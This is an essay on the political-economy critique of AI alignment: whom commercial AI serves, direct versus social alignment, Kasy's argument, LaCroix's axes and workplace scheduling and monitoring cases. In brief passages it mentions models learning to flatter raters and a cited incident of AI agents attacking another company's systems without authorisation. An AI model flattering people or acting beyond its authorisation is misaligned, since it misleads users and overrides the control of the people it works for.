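# Whom AI alignment serves: the political-economy critique that it favours firms and investors over workers and the public

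## What alignment means and why critics ask whom it serves

AI alignment is the degree to which an artificial intelligence system pursues the goals of some party. The phrase also names the research field that tries to make AI systems do so. Much of that research assumes the party is a designer or simply "humans", and focuses on how to make the system pursue that party's goals. Economists and scholars of labour and technology have developed a political-economy critique that asks which humans AI will serve. Its proponents expect commercial AI to serve the firms and investors that fund and control it, sometimes at the expense of workers and the public, and they think the word "alignment" makes this harder to notice. Their opponents reply that nobody can make an AI system serve the public good, or any other goal, without first learning how to make it reliably do what someone wants.

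Suppose a clothing retailer buys an AI system to schedule and score its sales staff, and asks it to increase sales per paid hour. The system scores every sales assistant on speed and manner, gives the busiest shifts to the strongest sellers, and leaves the weaker ones a few quiet hours on weekday mornings. Sales per paid hour rise, and the software has no bugs and follows every instruction. Is the system aligned if an assistant who used to work most of the week now gets too few hours to cover the rent?

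Most of this has already happened, with cruder software. Knowledge at Wharton's *On the Clock* describes a scheduler that Ann Taylor, an American women's clothing chain, installed well before today's AI models existed. The chain spent a year studying how its staff worked and set time standards, such as three seconds to greet a customer and 32 seconds to fold a sweater. The scheduler, built by an outside software firm, then gave the best hours to the employees with the highest sales. One worker who had held a regular 34-hour week got eight hours in some weeks. This is a single case from newspaper interviews, so it is weak evidence about the average employee.

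Two retail specialists at Wharton disliked the scheduler for different reasons. Erin Armendinger thought it would push staff into hard selling and drive customers away. If so, the system was hurting Ann Taylor itself, and giving it a better target might have fixed the problem. Stephen Hoch observed that people who get only a few bad hours tend to look for another job, and wondered whether executives wanted that. If his guess was right, the scheduler was working as intended, and no improvement in the software would have helped the worker with eight hours.

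The imagined retailer is content with its purchase, so Armendinger's worry does not arise there. The system is aligned with the retailer but not with the assistant who lost the hours. One cannot say whether a system is aligned without naming a party, just as one cannot say whether a lawyer is loyal without naming the client. In *Aligned with Whom* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and the researcher Avital Balwit start from this point. They insist on stating whose goals a system follows, and they distinguish "direct alignment" with the system's operator from "social alignment" with everyone the system affects.

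### The parties between the model and the worker

In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent. Korinek and Balwit apply these terms to AI, with the system as the agent and the party it acts for as the principal. One system can have several principals, and they can want different things.

Several parties stand between a trained model and the person whose working day it changes. The developer trains the model. The operator deploys it and sets its standing instructions, meaning the ones that apply to every conversation or decision. A software vendor often sits between them, building a product on the developer's model and selling it on; where the vendor writes the standing instructions, it shares the operator's role. The user is whoever puts requests to the system and reads or hears what comes back. An affected third party lives with the results without directing the system at all.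 (Korinek and Balwit fold developer and operator into a single "operator" for simplicity, and grant that splitting the two complicates matters.)

A trial at Burger King involves most of these parties. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported that the chain was testing a voice assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants. Staff can ask Patty how to make a menu item, and Patty warns managers when a drink runs low. It can also track how often employees say words like "welcome" and "thank you" and share that with managers. Burger King told the Associated Press that the tool was meant for coaching and was "not about scoring individuals".

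| Party | In the retailer case | In the Burger King trial |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model inside the scheduler | OpenAI |
| Operator | The retailer | Burger King |
| User | The store manager who requests the rota | Restaurant staff and their managers |
| Affected third party | Sales assistants, shoppers | Customers |

The headset quickly blurs these roles. An employee who asks Patty for a recipe is a user. If they say "please" to a driver at the window a minute later, the system counts it for the manager, which puts them in much the same position as the sales assistant in the shop.

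Developers publish their own lists of principals. Anthropic names itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and end users as the principals of its Claude models. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's account of its published rules for model behaviour, every instruction has a level of authority, and neither users nor developers (the firms building products on its models, which Anthropic calls operators) can override certain hard rules. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, reads Anthropic's document as generally putting the company's own interests above those of users and operators. But a rule that outranks users does not necessarily profit the company. OpenAI's own example, a rule against helping to build a bomb, earns it nothing directly.

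The sales assistant who never types anything to the scheduler is on neither company's list. That does not mean a model has to ignore such a person. The bomb rule, for example, exists to protect bystanders. But the developer chose to write that rule, and bystanders cannot give the model instructions themselves.

How much this matters depends on what else the worker can do about the system. Corrin Kearney delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas, and Kearney's account in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) suggests that drivers there can do little. An app from the company Drivosity scores each trip from 0 to 100 on acceleration, braking, cornering and speed. Kearney says the store expects scores above 85, managers write up anyone who falls short, and low scorers eventually lose access to the Domino's system. Braking hard to avoid a collision can lower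 the score. Kearney is also a driver captain and has to write up colleagues based on scores that Kearney distrusts. This is one worker's account, and neither Domino's nor Drivosity answered the reporter's questions.

British call centres show more variation. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3 per cent of respondents in a survey of telecoms and finance centres faced constant voice recording, typically with software that rated the emotional tone of the call by criteria workers could not see. None of these workers was a principal of the software, but they felt less negative about it where managers could correct its mistakes and staff could challenge a score.

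### Who sets a model's goals

The goals of a system like the retailer's can come from two places, each controlled by a different party. One is the training of the underlying model. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not yet useful. In preference training, the developer then has the model produce several answers to the same request, and a rater marks which is better. The rater may be a person following written guidelines or another AI model following written principles. The developer commonly trains a second model to predict those marks, then adjusts the first over many rounds so that its answers earn higher predicted marks. The finished model leans towards whatever the raters rewarded, even if nobody meant to reward it. For example, if raters tend to prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter. The developer hires the raters or picks the rating model,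 and decides what the guidelines say. At Anthropic the central text is a "constitution". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) lists ranking responses among the constitution's uses.

The retailer becomes involved only after all this, when it gives the model standing instructions that work within the limits the developer has trained in.

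The other place is a target that someone writes down. A scheduler or a driving score may involve no preference training, only a number to increase, such as sales per paid hour. In *The Means of Prediction*, the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy (2025) defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises some measurable reward, and points out that a person has to choose the reward. In the shop, the retailer chooses it or accepts the vendor's default. Modern products often combine the two, with a preference-trained model working towards an operator's target. The shop assistant has no say over the rating guidelines or the target.

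### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, who did early work on aligning language models at OpenAI, proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment in April 2018. An AI system, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano has since called this "intent alignment", for instance in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The word "trying" matters because an assistant can be aligned and still make mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Better knowledge would make it more useful but not more aligned. Likewise, a scheduler that overlooks a public holiday and leaves the shop short of staff has made a mistake, but it may still be perfectly aligned with the retailer.

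H is a placeholder, so the scheduler in the example is aligned if H is the retailer but not if H is the sales assistant, even though its decisions are the same. If a staff cooperative ran the shop and set the software to share the hours evenly, that system would be aligned with the cooperative. The definition requires a principal but doesn't specify who it should be. Christiano intended this, to separate the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right. Other researchers objected that "alignment" was already used for both problems together, and Christiano accepted that a broader definition would be defensible.

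Christiano also conceded that "what H wants" is even harder to define than "trying". The difficulty grows when H is an organisation. A retailer's shareholders may want lower wage costs this quarter while its store managers want to keep experienced staff, and a system that serves "the retailer" has to follow one group when the two disagree.

### The claims in dispute

Political economy is the study of who owns, who decides and who gains. In the shop, the developer owns the model and the retailer sets the target. The gains and losses do not simply divide capital from labour, because the strongest sellers get the hours their colleagues lose.

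Autor (2026), a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a fair objection in a review of Kasy's book. Customers who dislike a breakfast cereal stop buying it, and nobody calls for a political economy of cereal, so why does AI need one? The retailer case suggests part of an answer. People who buy cereal mostly eat it themselves or give it to their families, whereas the retailer buys scheduling software that sets the shop assistant's hours. The assistant can put some pressure on the retailer by quitting, but cannot switch the shop to a rival software firm.

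Three claims organise the debate. They are easy to run together.

The payer claim is that commercial AI will serve those who pay for it and control it when their interests conflict with other people's. Kasy is its most systematic recent advocate. Kasy argues that control over AI's objectives follows from control over the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build it. "Who controls these inputs controls AI," Kasy writes in a policy brief, *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026). Autor calls Kasy's general framing, that the basic conflicts over AI are among people, "almost self-evidently correct".

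The concealment claim is that talk of "alignment" hides conflicts of interest between groups of people. Kasy also makes this claim, under the name "ideological obfuscation", and Autor endorses it.

The precondition reply is that AI cannot serve any principal, private or public, until someone achieves technical alignment, the ability to make a system reliably try to do what its designer or operator wants. Christiano is again the main source. In a 2022 post, he distinguished this ability from the choices that companies, customers and legislators make about how to use it.

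These three positions are compatible. The payer claim is a prediction about how systems will behave, the concealment claim is about how a word affects public debate, and the precondition reply is about what researchers have to solve before anyone's choice of goals can take effect. The example of the retailer's scheduler cannot test the precondition reply, because it assumes that the software does what the retailer asked. That assumption is modest for a simple scheduler, but Christiano and other alignment researchers say nobody can yet take it for granted with the most capable AI systems.

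## Serving the operator and serving society

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, a scheduler that does exactly what the retailer asks is directly aligned, regardless of how it affects the staff, but it is socially aligned only if its goals fit those of society at large.

Korinek and Balwit explain the difference between direct and social alignment with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. But the data contain existing bias, and the program learns to use names, addresses and colleges as stand-ins for race. Its choices are biased despite Ted's intentions, which is a failure of direct alignment. Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network, and tells it to maximise engagement. It succeeds, and political polarisation rises steeply. Mark finds out and changes nothing. His system is directly aligned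 but not socially aligned.

The two examples do not quite show that each kind of alignment can fail without the other, because Ted's program also wrongs the applicants it rejects. A clearer example would be software that an employer installs to find staff who are talking about forming a union, but that finds none because of a bug. It would fail the employer without harming anyone else.

Korinek and Balwit also give a second version of Mark's story, in which the feed and the polarisation are the same but Mark is dismayed. They class this version as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. The two versions differ only in what the operator wants, and only a dismayed Mark would want to give the system a better goal. Outsiders can rarely tell which version applies to a real company, and any company can say that it never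 intended the harm. How it acts after learning of the harm is better evidence of what it wants.

### Effects on people outside the deal

The gap between direct and social alignment consists of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated for the harms or made to pay for the benefits. Korinek and Balwit's examples include surveillance, unfair screening of loan applicants and, as a benefit, a research tool whose discoveries help many people besides its developer. They accept some harmful externalities. In their view, a system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs "may well be worth implementing", as long as someone has weighed the value against the job losses.

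They class lost wages as a "pecuniary" externality, meaning one that works through prices. Factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing directly, whereas scheduling software hurts many shop workers by lowering the going wage. If enough shops need fewer hours of staff time, pay for sales assistants falls, even at shops that never bought the software. The money these workers lose goes to employers or, through lower prices, to customers, so economists traditionally treat pecuniary externalities as transfers, which move money around without wasting any.

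*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020) gives a simple model in which competitive firms, left alone, choose the technology that produces the most output. The result is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Pareto efficiency doesn't limit inequality, though, and the result can be very unequal because people's incomes depend on the assets and skills they happen to have.

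### Three scheduling systems

Suppose the retailer can replace its old rota with one of two schedulers. The figures here are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year. System A changes shifts at short notice to follow the flow of shoppers. It raises profit by 100 and benefits customers by 10 because they queue less, but it leaves the staff 140 worse off. Some of that loss is pay, and some is money and time that nobody else receives, such as childcare that parents book and then cannot use. System B forecasts busy periods and posts the rota weeks ahead. It benefits the retailer by 70, the staff by 5 and customers by 10.

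The retailer picks A, because 100 is more than 70. Direct alignment succeeds, but social alignment fails because A leaves everyone together 30 worse off, while B would have left them 85 better off.

| System | Retailer | Workers | Customers | Plain total | Total with workers' dollars counted at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | −140 | +10 | −30 | −100 |
| B | +70 | +5 | +10 | +85 | +87.5 |
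| C | +120 | −100 | 0 | +20 | −30 |

One can object to A without taking the workers' side. A beats B on the totals only if a worker's dollar is counted at less than about 21 cents. If the staff paid the retailer 40 to choose B, both would be better off than under A. The retailer would end up with 110 instead of 100, and the staff would lose 35 overall instead of 140. But the staff would first have to know what A would cost them, agree on who should pay, and trust the retailer not to demand more later. A tax could have the same effect, and Korinek and Balwit list taxes among their remedies. If the retailer had to pay 140 for the harm A does, it would lose 40 on A and choose B.

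System C is harder to judge. It replaces some of the staff, raises profit by 120, cuts wages by 100 and leaves customers where they were. The unweighted total is +20, so C passes. Bargaining wouldn't stop it either, since the staff would pay at most 100 to prevent something worth 120 to the retailer. But C fails if a worker's dollar counts for more than 1.2 times the retailer's. At a weight of 1.5, for example, the wage loss becomes 150 and the total is −30.

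Why might a worker's dollar count for more? Korinek and Stiglitz's model helps to separate the reasons. They imagine a planner who maximises

W = Σ θᵢ uᵢ(cᵢ),

where cᵢ is what person i consumes, uᵢ is the well-being that person gets from it, and θᵢ is the weight the planner gives that person. An extra dollar for person i therefore adds the weight θᵢ multiplied by the well-being that one more dollar brings. A weight of 1.5 in the table could mean that the workers are poorer than the owners and need the dollar more. It could also mean that the planner simply gives workers priority.

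Whether C should go ahead then depends on what else the planner can do. A planner that can move money freely should allow C and make the retailer hand over, say, 110 of its 120, which leaves both sides ahead. A planner that cannot move money can only choose the technology, and Korinek and Stiglitz find that the more weight such a planner puts on workers, the less it automates. Real governments are somewhere in between. In the paper's current version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) add that steering technology towards workers does more good where safety nets are less efficient. They also find that these benefits eventually shrink as technology makes labour less valuable, and that the best policy then shifts towards redistribution.

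So two people can agree on every figure for system C and still disagree about whether it is socially aligned. Part of the dispute over commercial AI is likewise about distribution, and showing that a system raises total output cannot settle it.

Economists have also found reasons why pecuniary externalities can waste resources as well as move them. One is that people who lose their jobs often cannot borrow. Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, model workers whose pay drops when a firm automates their occupation and recovers slowly as they find other work. These workers need money most in the early years, but firms do not take that into account when they decide how fast to automate. Firms therefore automate too quickly, even by the standards of a government that does not care about equality. In an earlier draft, which fitted the model to American data, Beraja and Zorzi (2023)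 estimated that the best policy would lengthen the half-life of automation, roughly the time it takes to get halfway through, from 15 years to 22. Displaced workers would gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19 per cent and new generations 0.08 per cent.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) goes further, arguing that automation can hurt owners too, because workers are also customers. If a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, automating it saves a firm $70. In the paper's illustrative case, a displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are ten firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Every firm has the same incentive to automate. With very many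 firms, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits, so on this account even a planner who cared nothing for workers would want less automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the result a deadweight loss, meaning one that benefits nobody. That seems too strong for their basic model, because its firms still sell the same quantity of goods at lower prices, and its total counts profits and wages but not what shoppers save. The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's goods, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that relaxing this assumption shrinks the problem without removing it. Their mechanism is a good reason not to assume that owners always gain what workers lose, but it does not show how large the effect is in any real industry.

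### Whether society has a ranking to follow

Each total in the table comes from a social welfare function, a rule that scores every option and treats the highest-scoring one as what society prefers. The plain total counts every dollar equally, whoever gets it. A utilitarian function adds up well-being instead. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the well-being of the worst-off person, so it would rule out C at any level of profit if the people losing their jobs were already the worst off. Korinek and Balwit see why such functions appeal to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise a number. They also warn that a bad function does harm even when the people imposing it mean well.

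Trying to work out what society wants from what its members want, instead of choosing a function, can fail to give an answer. Imagine three people voting on how the shop should set its hours. The options are the software alone, the software with a guaranteed minimum of hours for everyone, and the old rota. The owner prefers them in that order. A weak seller wants the guarantee first, the old rota second and the software alone last. A strong seller wants the old rota first, the software alone second and the guarantee last, because it gives some of the best hours to colleagues. Two of the three prefer the software alone to the guarantee, two prefer the guarantee to the old rota, and two prefer the old rota to the software alone. Each option loses to another in a majority vote, so none is best.

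The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved that changing the voting method does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern statement, which sets five conditions for turning individual rankings into a social one:

- The method copes with any rankings people might have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, without cycles.
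- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method of combining individual preferences meets all five conditions. Korinek and Balwit conclude that an AI system cannot, in general, have a complete set of social preferences to follow.

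The theorem does not rule out the sums in the table. Arrow's methods could use only each person's ranking of the options, because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who accepts such comparisons can avoid the theorem's conclusion and use either utilitarian or Rawlsian rules. Counting a worker's dollar at 1.5 is a comparison of this kind. According to the encyclopedia's companion entry, *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen argued that a planner may need such comparisons to judge which outcome is best for society.

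Without any such information, it is hard even to say why C looks worse than its mirror image. The encyclopedia gives the example of taking money from rich Peter to give to poor Paul, and then the same transfer when Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, so someone who knows only their preferences cannot tell the cases apart.

Korinek and Balwit instead settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves the rest unranked. Most people agree that saving lives is good and that active discrimination against minorities is bad, even if they agree on little else. Korinek and Balwit define an AI system as socially aligned if it never goes against a ranking on which society generally agrees. The definition does not constrain the system where society has no agreed ranking.

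But a partial ordering may help least where employers and workers disagree. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, worked out what happens to Arrow's result when the social ranking may have gaps. There must then be a group whose shared preferences society always follows, and whenever two members of the group disagree about which of two options is better, society does not rank those two options. If the group includes both the retailer and its staff, systems A and B go unranked even though their totals differ by 115, because the retailer prefers A and the staff prefer B. If the group leaves the staff out, their objection alone cannot block a ranking.

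Korinek and Balwit accept near-universal agreement in place of unanimity, so one retailer's preference for A need not block a view that everyone else shares. Their examples suggest that society comes close to agreement about automation or monitoring in extreme cases. They think nearly everyone may agree that nobody should build a superhuman AI that displaces all human labour without making sure people have enough to live on. This is plausible, though they cite no survey. But agreement on that case would not settle what society thinks of a shop that replaces four of its twenty assistants.

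They say that many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to be worth any benefit, but that tracking individuals can be useful and a tax or fee might suit it better than a ban. European data-protection law gives people a right of access to information about themselves, but that right doesn't settle whether an employer should be monitoring them at all. The British call-centre workers in Pannini and Benassi's survey minded the software less where staff could challenge a score. People's views on monitoring may therefore depend on its terms, so asking whether they are for or against it may not produce a stable answer.

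Korinek and Balwit say that a company whose AI takes customers from a rival can be socially aligned despite the harm, because society has agreed to let companies compete within the law. They separate this from cases where people are still in conflict and any choice will be contentious, which they leave to governance, and so to politics. An employer might take the law's silence on shift patterns as permission, but the law could be silent either because society has agreed to leave the matter to employers or because it has never resolved the argument.

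### LaCroix's three axes

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) also starts from the economics of principals and agents, but sorts the failures along three "axes".

The objectives axis concerns the gap between what a system maximises and what its principal wants. For example, police forces use prediction software to reduce crime, but developers have no data on future crimes, so they train the software on past arrests. Arrest data partly reflects where officers were sent, so the software sends them back to the same neighbourhoods. They make more arrests there, and developers train the next version on those arrests.

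The information axis concerns what the principal can see. An outside party may be unable to verify a system's results, the system's workings may be hidden while it acts, or a buyer may be unable to judge its abilities before giving it a task. The principals axis concerns the different wants of the people a system might serve.

Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on the others. The retailer could give its scheduler a perfect target and inspect every decision it makes, and the shop assistant would still be short of hours. Progress on one axis can even set back another. A scheduler that has to respect the wishes of forty employees as well as the retailer's has a more complicated target, which is easier to get wrong.

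LaCroix's principals axis covers much the same ground as social alignment. LaCroix more usefully treats information as a form of power between people. Developers and firms can examine a system's design and data, while the people it affects often cannot inspect it or contest its decisions. A pizza driver who does not know how hard braking affects an app's score will struggle to show that the score is unfair.

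LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance and that engineering alone cannot solve it. The principals axis supports this conclusion well, but the other two support it less, since producing better crime data and better tools for inspecting models is partly engineering work. LaCroix also presents the framework as a complement to technical work. Someone who thinks technical alignment has to come first could accept all three axes.

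The weak point in LaCroix's argument is how it divides people into two groups. LaCroix uses "shareholders" in an unusual sense, to mean everyone directly involved in creating, deploying or profiting from a system. That includes companies and developers, but also regulators, consumers and end users. "Stakeholders" are the people the system affects. LaCroix says the groups often overlap, and expects the most serious misalignment where they are distinct, as when an algorithm raises profits at the public's expense.

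The crew member wearing the Burger King headset is an end user, so LaCroix's grouping puts them with Burger King and OpenAI among the shareholders. But if anyone objects to a machine counting how often staff say "thank you", it will probably be the crew member, and the objection will be to Burger King. Mark's feed raises the same problem, since the people it polarises are its users. In both cases, the conflict that the critics care about is between members of the same group.

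LaCroix could answer, correctly, that the crew member is also a stakeholder, but then the labels no longer show who is in conflict with whom. LaCroix's own discussion of power also leaves out users. It lists developers, firms and regulators as the shareholders with privileged access to a system's design. Korinek and Balwit blur a similar line when they discuss competition between companies, putting a company's workers, shareholders and suppliers into one subgroup with "a clear interest in the corporation doing well". But the retailer does better under system A than under system B, while its workers are 145 worse off.

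Some users do gain, however. Customers gain 10 from system A, although those short queues come partly from making staff worse off. The store manager who requests the rota may earn a bonus from it. It is safer to ask both whether each person gains from the system and whether they can change its goals. The customer gains but has little say beyond shopping elsewhere. The crew member uses the headset all day and cannot change what it counts.

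## The argument that AI serves those who control and pay for it

The Burger King crew member cannot change what the headset counts because other people have already decided it. In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy tries to explain in general who makes such decisions and what they will choose. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system maximises a measurable objective that somebody has chosen.
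2. Whoever controls the means of prediction (the data, computing power, expertise and energy that go into AI) chooses that objective.
3. In a capitalist economy, the people and companies in control mostly seek profit.
4. The most profitable objective often differs from the one that would be best for society.
5. So where profit and social welfare conflict, AI will serve those who control it.

Kasy gives the example of a hiring algorithm that rejects applicants who are likely to have caring duties at home. He thinks the algorithm is working as intended, because rejecting carers is good for profits, though a computer scientist might look for an error. Likewise, an insurer's algorithm that screens out people who are likely to fall ill does what the insurer wants. He concludes that most harm from AI comes from the choice of objective, which better engineering cannot fix.

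He doesn't expect kinder engineers to fix it either. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a New York research centre that studies inequality, he said that someone at Facebook may sincerely want to avoid harming teenagers' mental health, but the company still has to sell advertising.

The conclusion also assumes that the AI system pursues the objective its controllers chose, and that outsiders cannot make them choose a different one. Kasy allows exceptions to the second assumption. He thinks strikes, boycotts, lawsuits and regulation give outsiders leverage, and he wants them to use it. His conclusion is therefore best read as a forecast of what happens where outsiders have little leverage.

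### Whether a chatbot has an objective

*The political economy of AI* (Kasy, 2023) gave the boldest form of the first premise, that AI systems maximise "a single, measurable objective". That describes a scheduler well, but it is unclear what number a chatbot that helps with cover letters, rashes and tax forms would maximise.

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy describes a language model's objective as a weighted mix of how well it predicts the next word and how highly human raters score its answers. The owner's values enter mainly through the raters' scores. Any two scores can be combined into a single objective this way, but Kasy's argument also requires that objective to capture what the owner wants and to govern what the system does.

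For chatbots, both are only partly true. Raters can reward flattery that no owner asked for. After training, an operator can redirect the model with a page of instructions, which lets many businesses use the same model for their own goals, though none of them built it. In a review of Kasy's book, *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao (2026) adds that a large neural network may learn something other than its formal objective. For instance, a system that predicts exam results may rely on hidden proxies that nobody could guess from the objective. Tao also notes that the book is mostly about predictive systems and has only a short subsection on chatbots.

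Kasy's example of an owner's values entering a chatbot is Grok, which Elon Musk controls. Kasy writes that it came to produce far-right and antisemitic posts regularly. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, an excuse that Autor, reviewing the book, finds unconvincing. The episode is awkward for Kasy's argument whether or not Musk was right. If he was, the system failed to pursue its owner's objective, and if he wasn't, the posts look more like an owner's politics than a search for profit.

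When the Stone Center interviewer asked whether AI might ever escape human control, Kasy said "I don't think so", because everything comes down to a number that some human picks. His argument doesn't need this claim, which is hard to defend because picking the number doesn't always determine what an AI will do. The economist Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, without authorisation.

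### Who controls the means of prediction

Kasy bases the second premise partly on scaling laws. From about 2020, researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere found that a language model's errors fall predictably as developers add data and computing power, though each addition helps less than the one before. They also found that design mattered less than scale. A company that wanted to lead therefore had to outspend its rivals. By February 2026, Kasy reports, OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion, and this competition had squeezed out universities and other non-commercial developers.

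Open-weight models complicate this argument. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and train it further towards their own goals. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models take to match the scores of earlier proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that two slightly older Chinese models could already do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. It also described fears that models will become a commodity.

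Open models' lag of a few months is hard to reconcile with the idea that a handful of companies decide what all AI is for. But those companies keep some power. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none fully disclosed how its training data was put together. The next open model also depends on some developer spending a lot of money on it and then giving it away.

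Open-weight models make little difference to the shop worker. A retailer that runs its scheduler on Kimi may save money and no longer depend on OpenAI, but the retailer still sets the scheduler's target. It may even gain control, because a firm with its own copy of a model can try to train away limits that the developer built in. Public bodies and communities can use the same freedom. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers, and a Māori broadcaster whose licence keeps voice recordings with the communities that gave them. Companies therefore need not control the means of prediction, although in most workplaces they do.

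Tao notes that expertise, one of the items on Kasy's list, gives technical workers bargaining power, which seems to conflict with Kasy's view that engineers can do little. Kasy could reply that a firm can easily replace one engineer who objects on moral grounds, but not a whole department on strike. Kasy does name technology workers among the groups that could change AI's direction.

Kasy allows exceptions to the third premise, since courts, police forces and secret services also choose objectives for AI but do not seek profit. The fourth premise is safe as long as "often" is not read as "always". The retailer's choice of system A over system B shows that profit and welfare can diverge, but a company that sells a good dictionary app makes money by helping its customers.

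### The breakfast cereal objection

Autor uses the example of breakfast cereal to question whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A cereal company also controls its factories and wants profit, but it earns nothing unless people like the cereal.

Kasy's answer, which Autor admires, is an analogy with enclosure. English villagers once had rights to use common land, for example to graze animals. Over several centuries, landowners turned that land into private property. Battelle Media's *Data Is Non Rivalrous. Why Have We Enclosed It?* (2026) formally defines enclosure as the removal of those common rights. Large landowners grew richer and small farmers poorer. In the Stone Center interview, Kasy says that AI developers are doing something similar with the internet by training models on the work of Wikipedia's editors, journalists and academics. He borrows Karl Marx's term "primitive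 accumulation", which means acquiring capital outside the market, rather than buying it as a cereal company buys its grain.

Copying data differs from fencing off land because everyone can still read an encyclopaedia article after a developer copies it, but a villager cannot graze a cow on a fenced field. Economists call goods like the article non-rival. Autor anticipates this reply and finds it "practically meaningless" when the machines seem poised to displace the translators and illustrators whose work trained them. Displacement is a serious harm, but it differs from enclosure because translators lose customers but still have their texts.

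Autor adds that enclosure made farming more productive, but few people gained from it and almost nobody had a democratic say in it. AI could follow the same course.

A larger gap in this answer to the cereal objection is that enclosure concerns where developers got their materials, not whom the finished system serves. If developers had paid every writer in full, the retailer's scheduler would still cut the same worker's hours. A better answer is that the worker has to live with software the retailer chose. But the same is true of many other things firms buy, and Autor notes that Kasy does not fully say whether his argument is about AI or about corporate power in general.

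If companies have enclosed people's data, the obvious remedy is to give people rights over it. The European Union's data-protection law already lets them withhold their data or have it deleted. Kasy argues that such rights cannot restore control, and gives the example of a health insurer that wants to predict a disease. In the simplest case it uses the equation

Ŷ = Xβ,

where X stands for publicly available facts about a person, Ŷ is the prediction and β is a set of weights that the insurer has to learn. To learn β, it asks volunteers for their health records. It can protect them with "differential privacy", which adds enough randomness that nobody can tell from the results whether a particular person took part. Volunteering is therefore almost harmless. But once the insurer has β, it can apply the equation to everybody, including people who refused to share anything, and turn away those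 who seem likely to have the disease. Deleting one record would hardly change β.

Kasy also doubts that people can freely refuse to share their data. They join a social network because their friends are on it, and then put up with its surveillance. He calls such networks "artificial natural monopolies" because their owners choose to block connections with rivals, whereas telephone companies put through calls to one another's customers.

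Kasy's argument works against individual rights over data, but not against every individual right. A law that stopped insurers from rejecting people over a predicted illness would protect someone no matter whose records produced β. Kasy might answer that passing such a law is itself a collective decision, and he does conclude that people have to govern data together.

### Four ways to pay for an AI assistant

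The payer claim combines payment and control, but the party that pays for an AI is often not the one that controls it. Suppose Joan, who has lost most of her hours at the shop, asks a chatbot what she can do about it. The underlying model is the same in each case below.

| How Joan gets the chatbot | Who pays | Who controls it | Whom it should favour in a conflict, if the payer claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
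| She subscribes | Joan | The developer | Joan, at least where she can tell good service from bad |
| It is free and carries advertising | Advertisers | The developer | The advertisers and the developer, within limits |
| Her employer provides it | The retailer | The retailer, within the developer's rules | The retailer |
| A government agency provides it | Taxpayers | Officials, within the developer's rules | The officials |

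If AI serves whoever pays for it, Joan's assistant should be loyal to her, because she pays for the subscription and the retailer does not. It should help her read her contract, look for other jobs and write a firm letter to the retailer. So the payer claim does not imply that commercial AI will always work against workers. But the developer still controls the training, and its interests sometimes differ from Joan's. For example, it would like her to keep subscribing even if a cheaper rival would suit her just as well.

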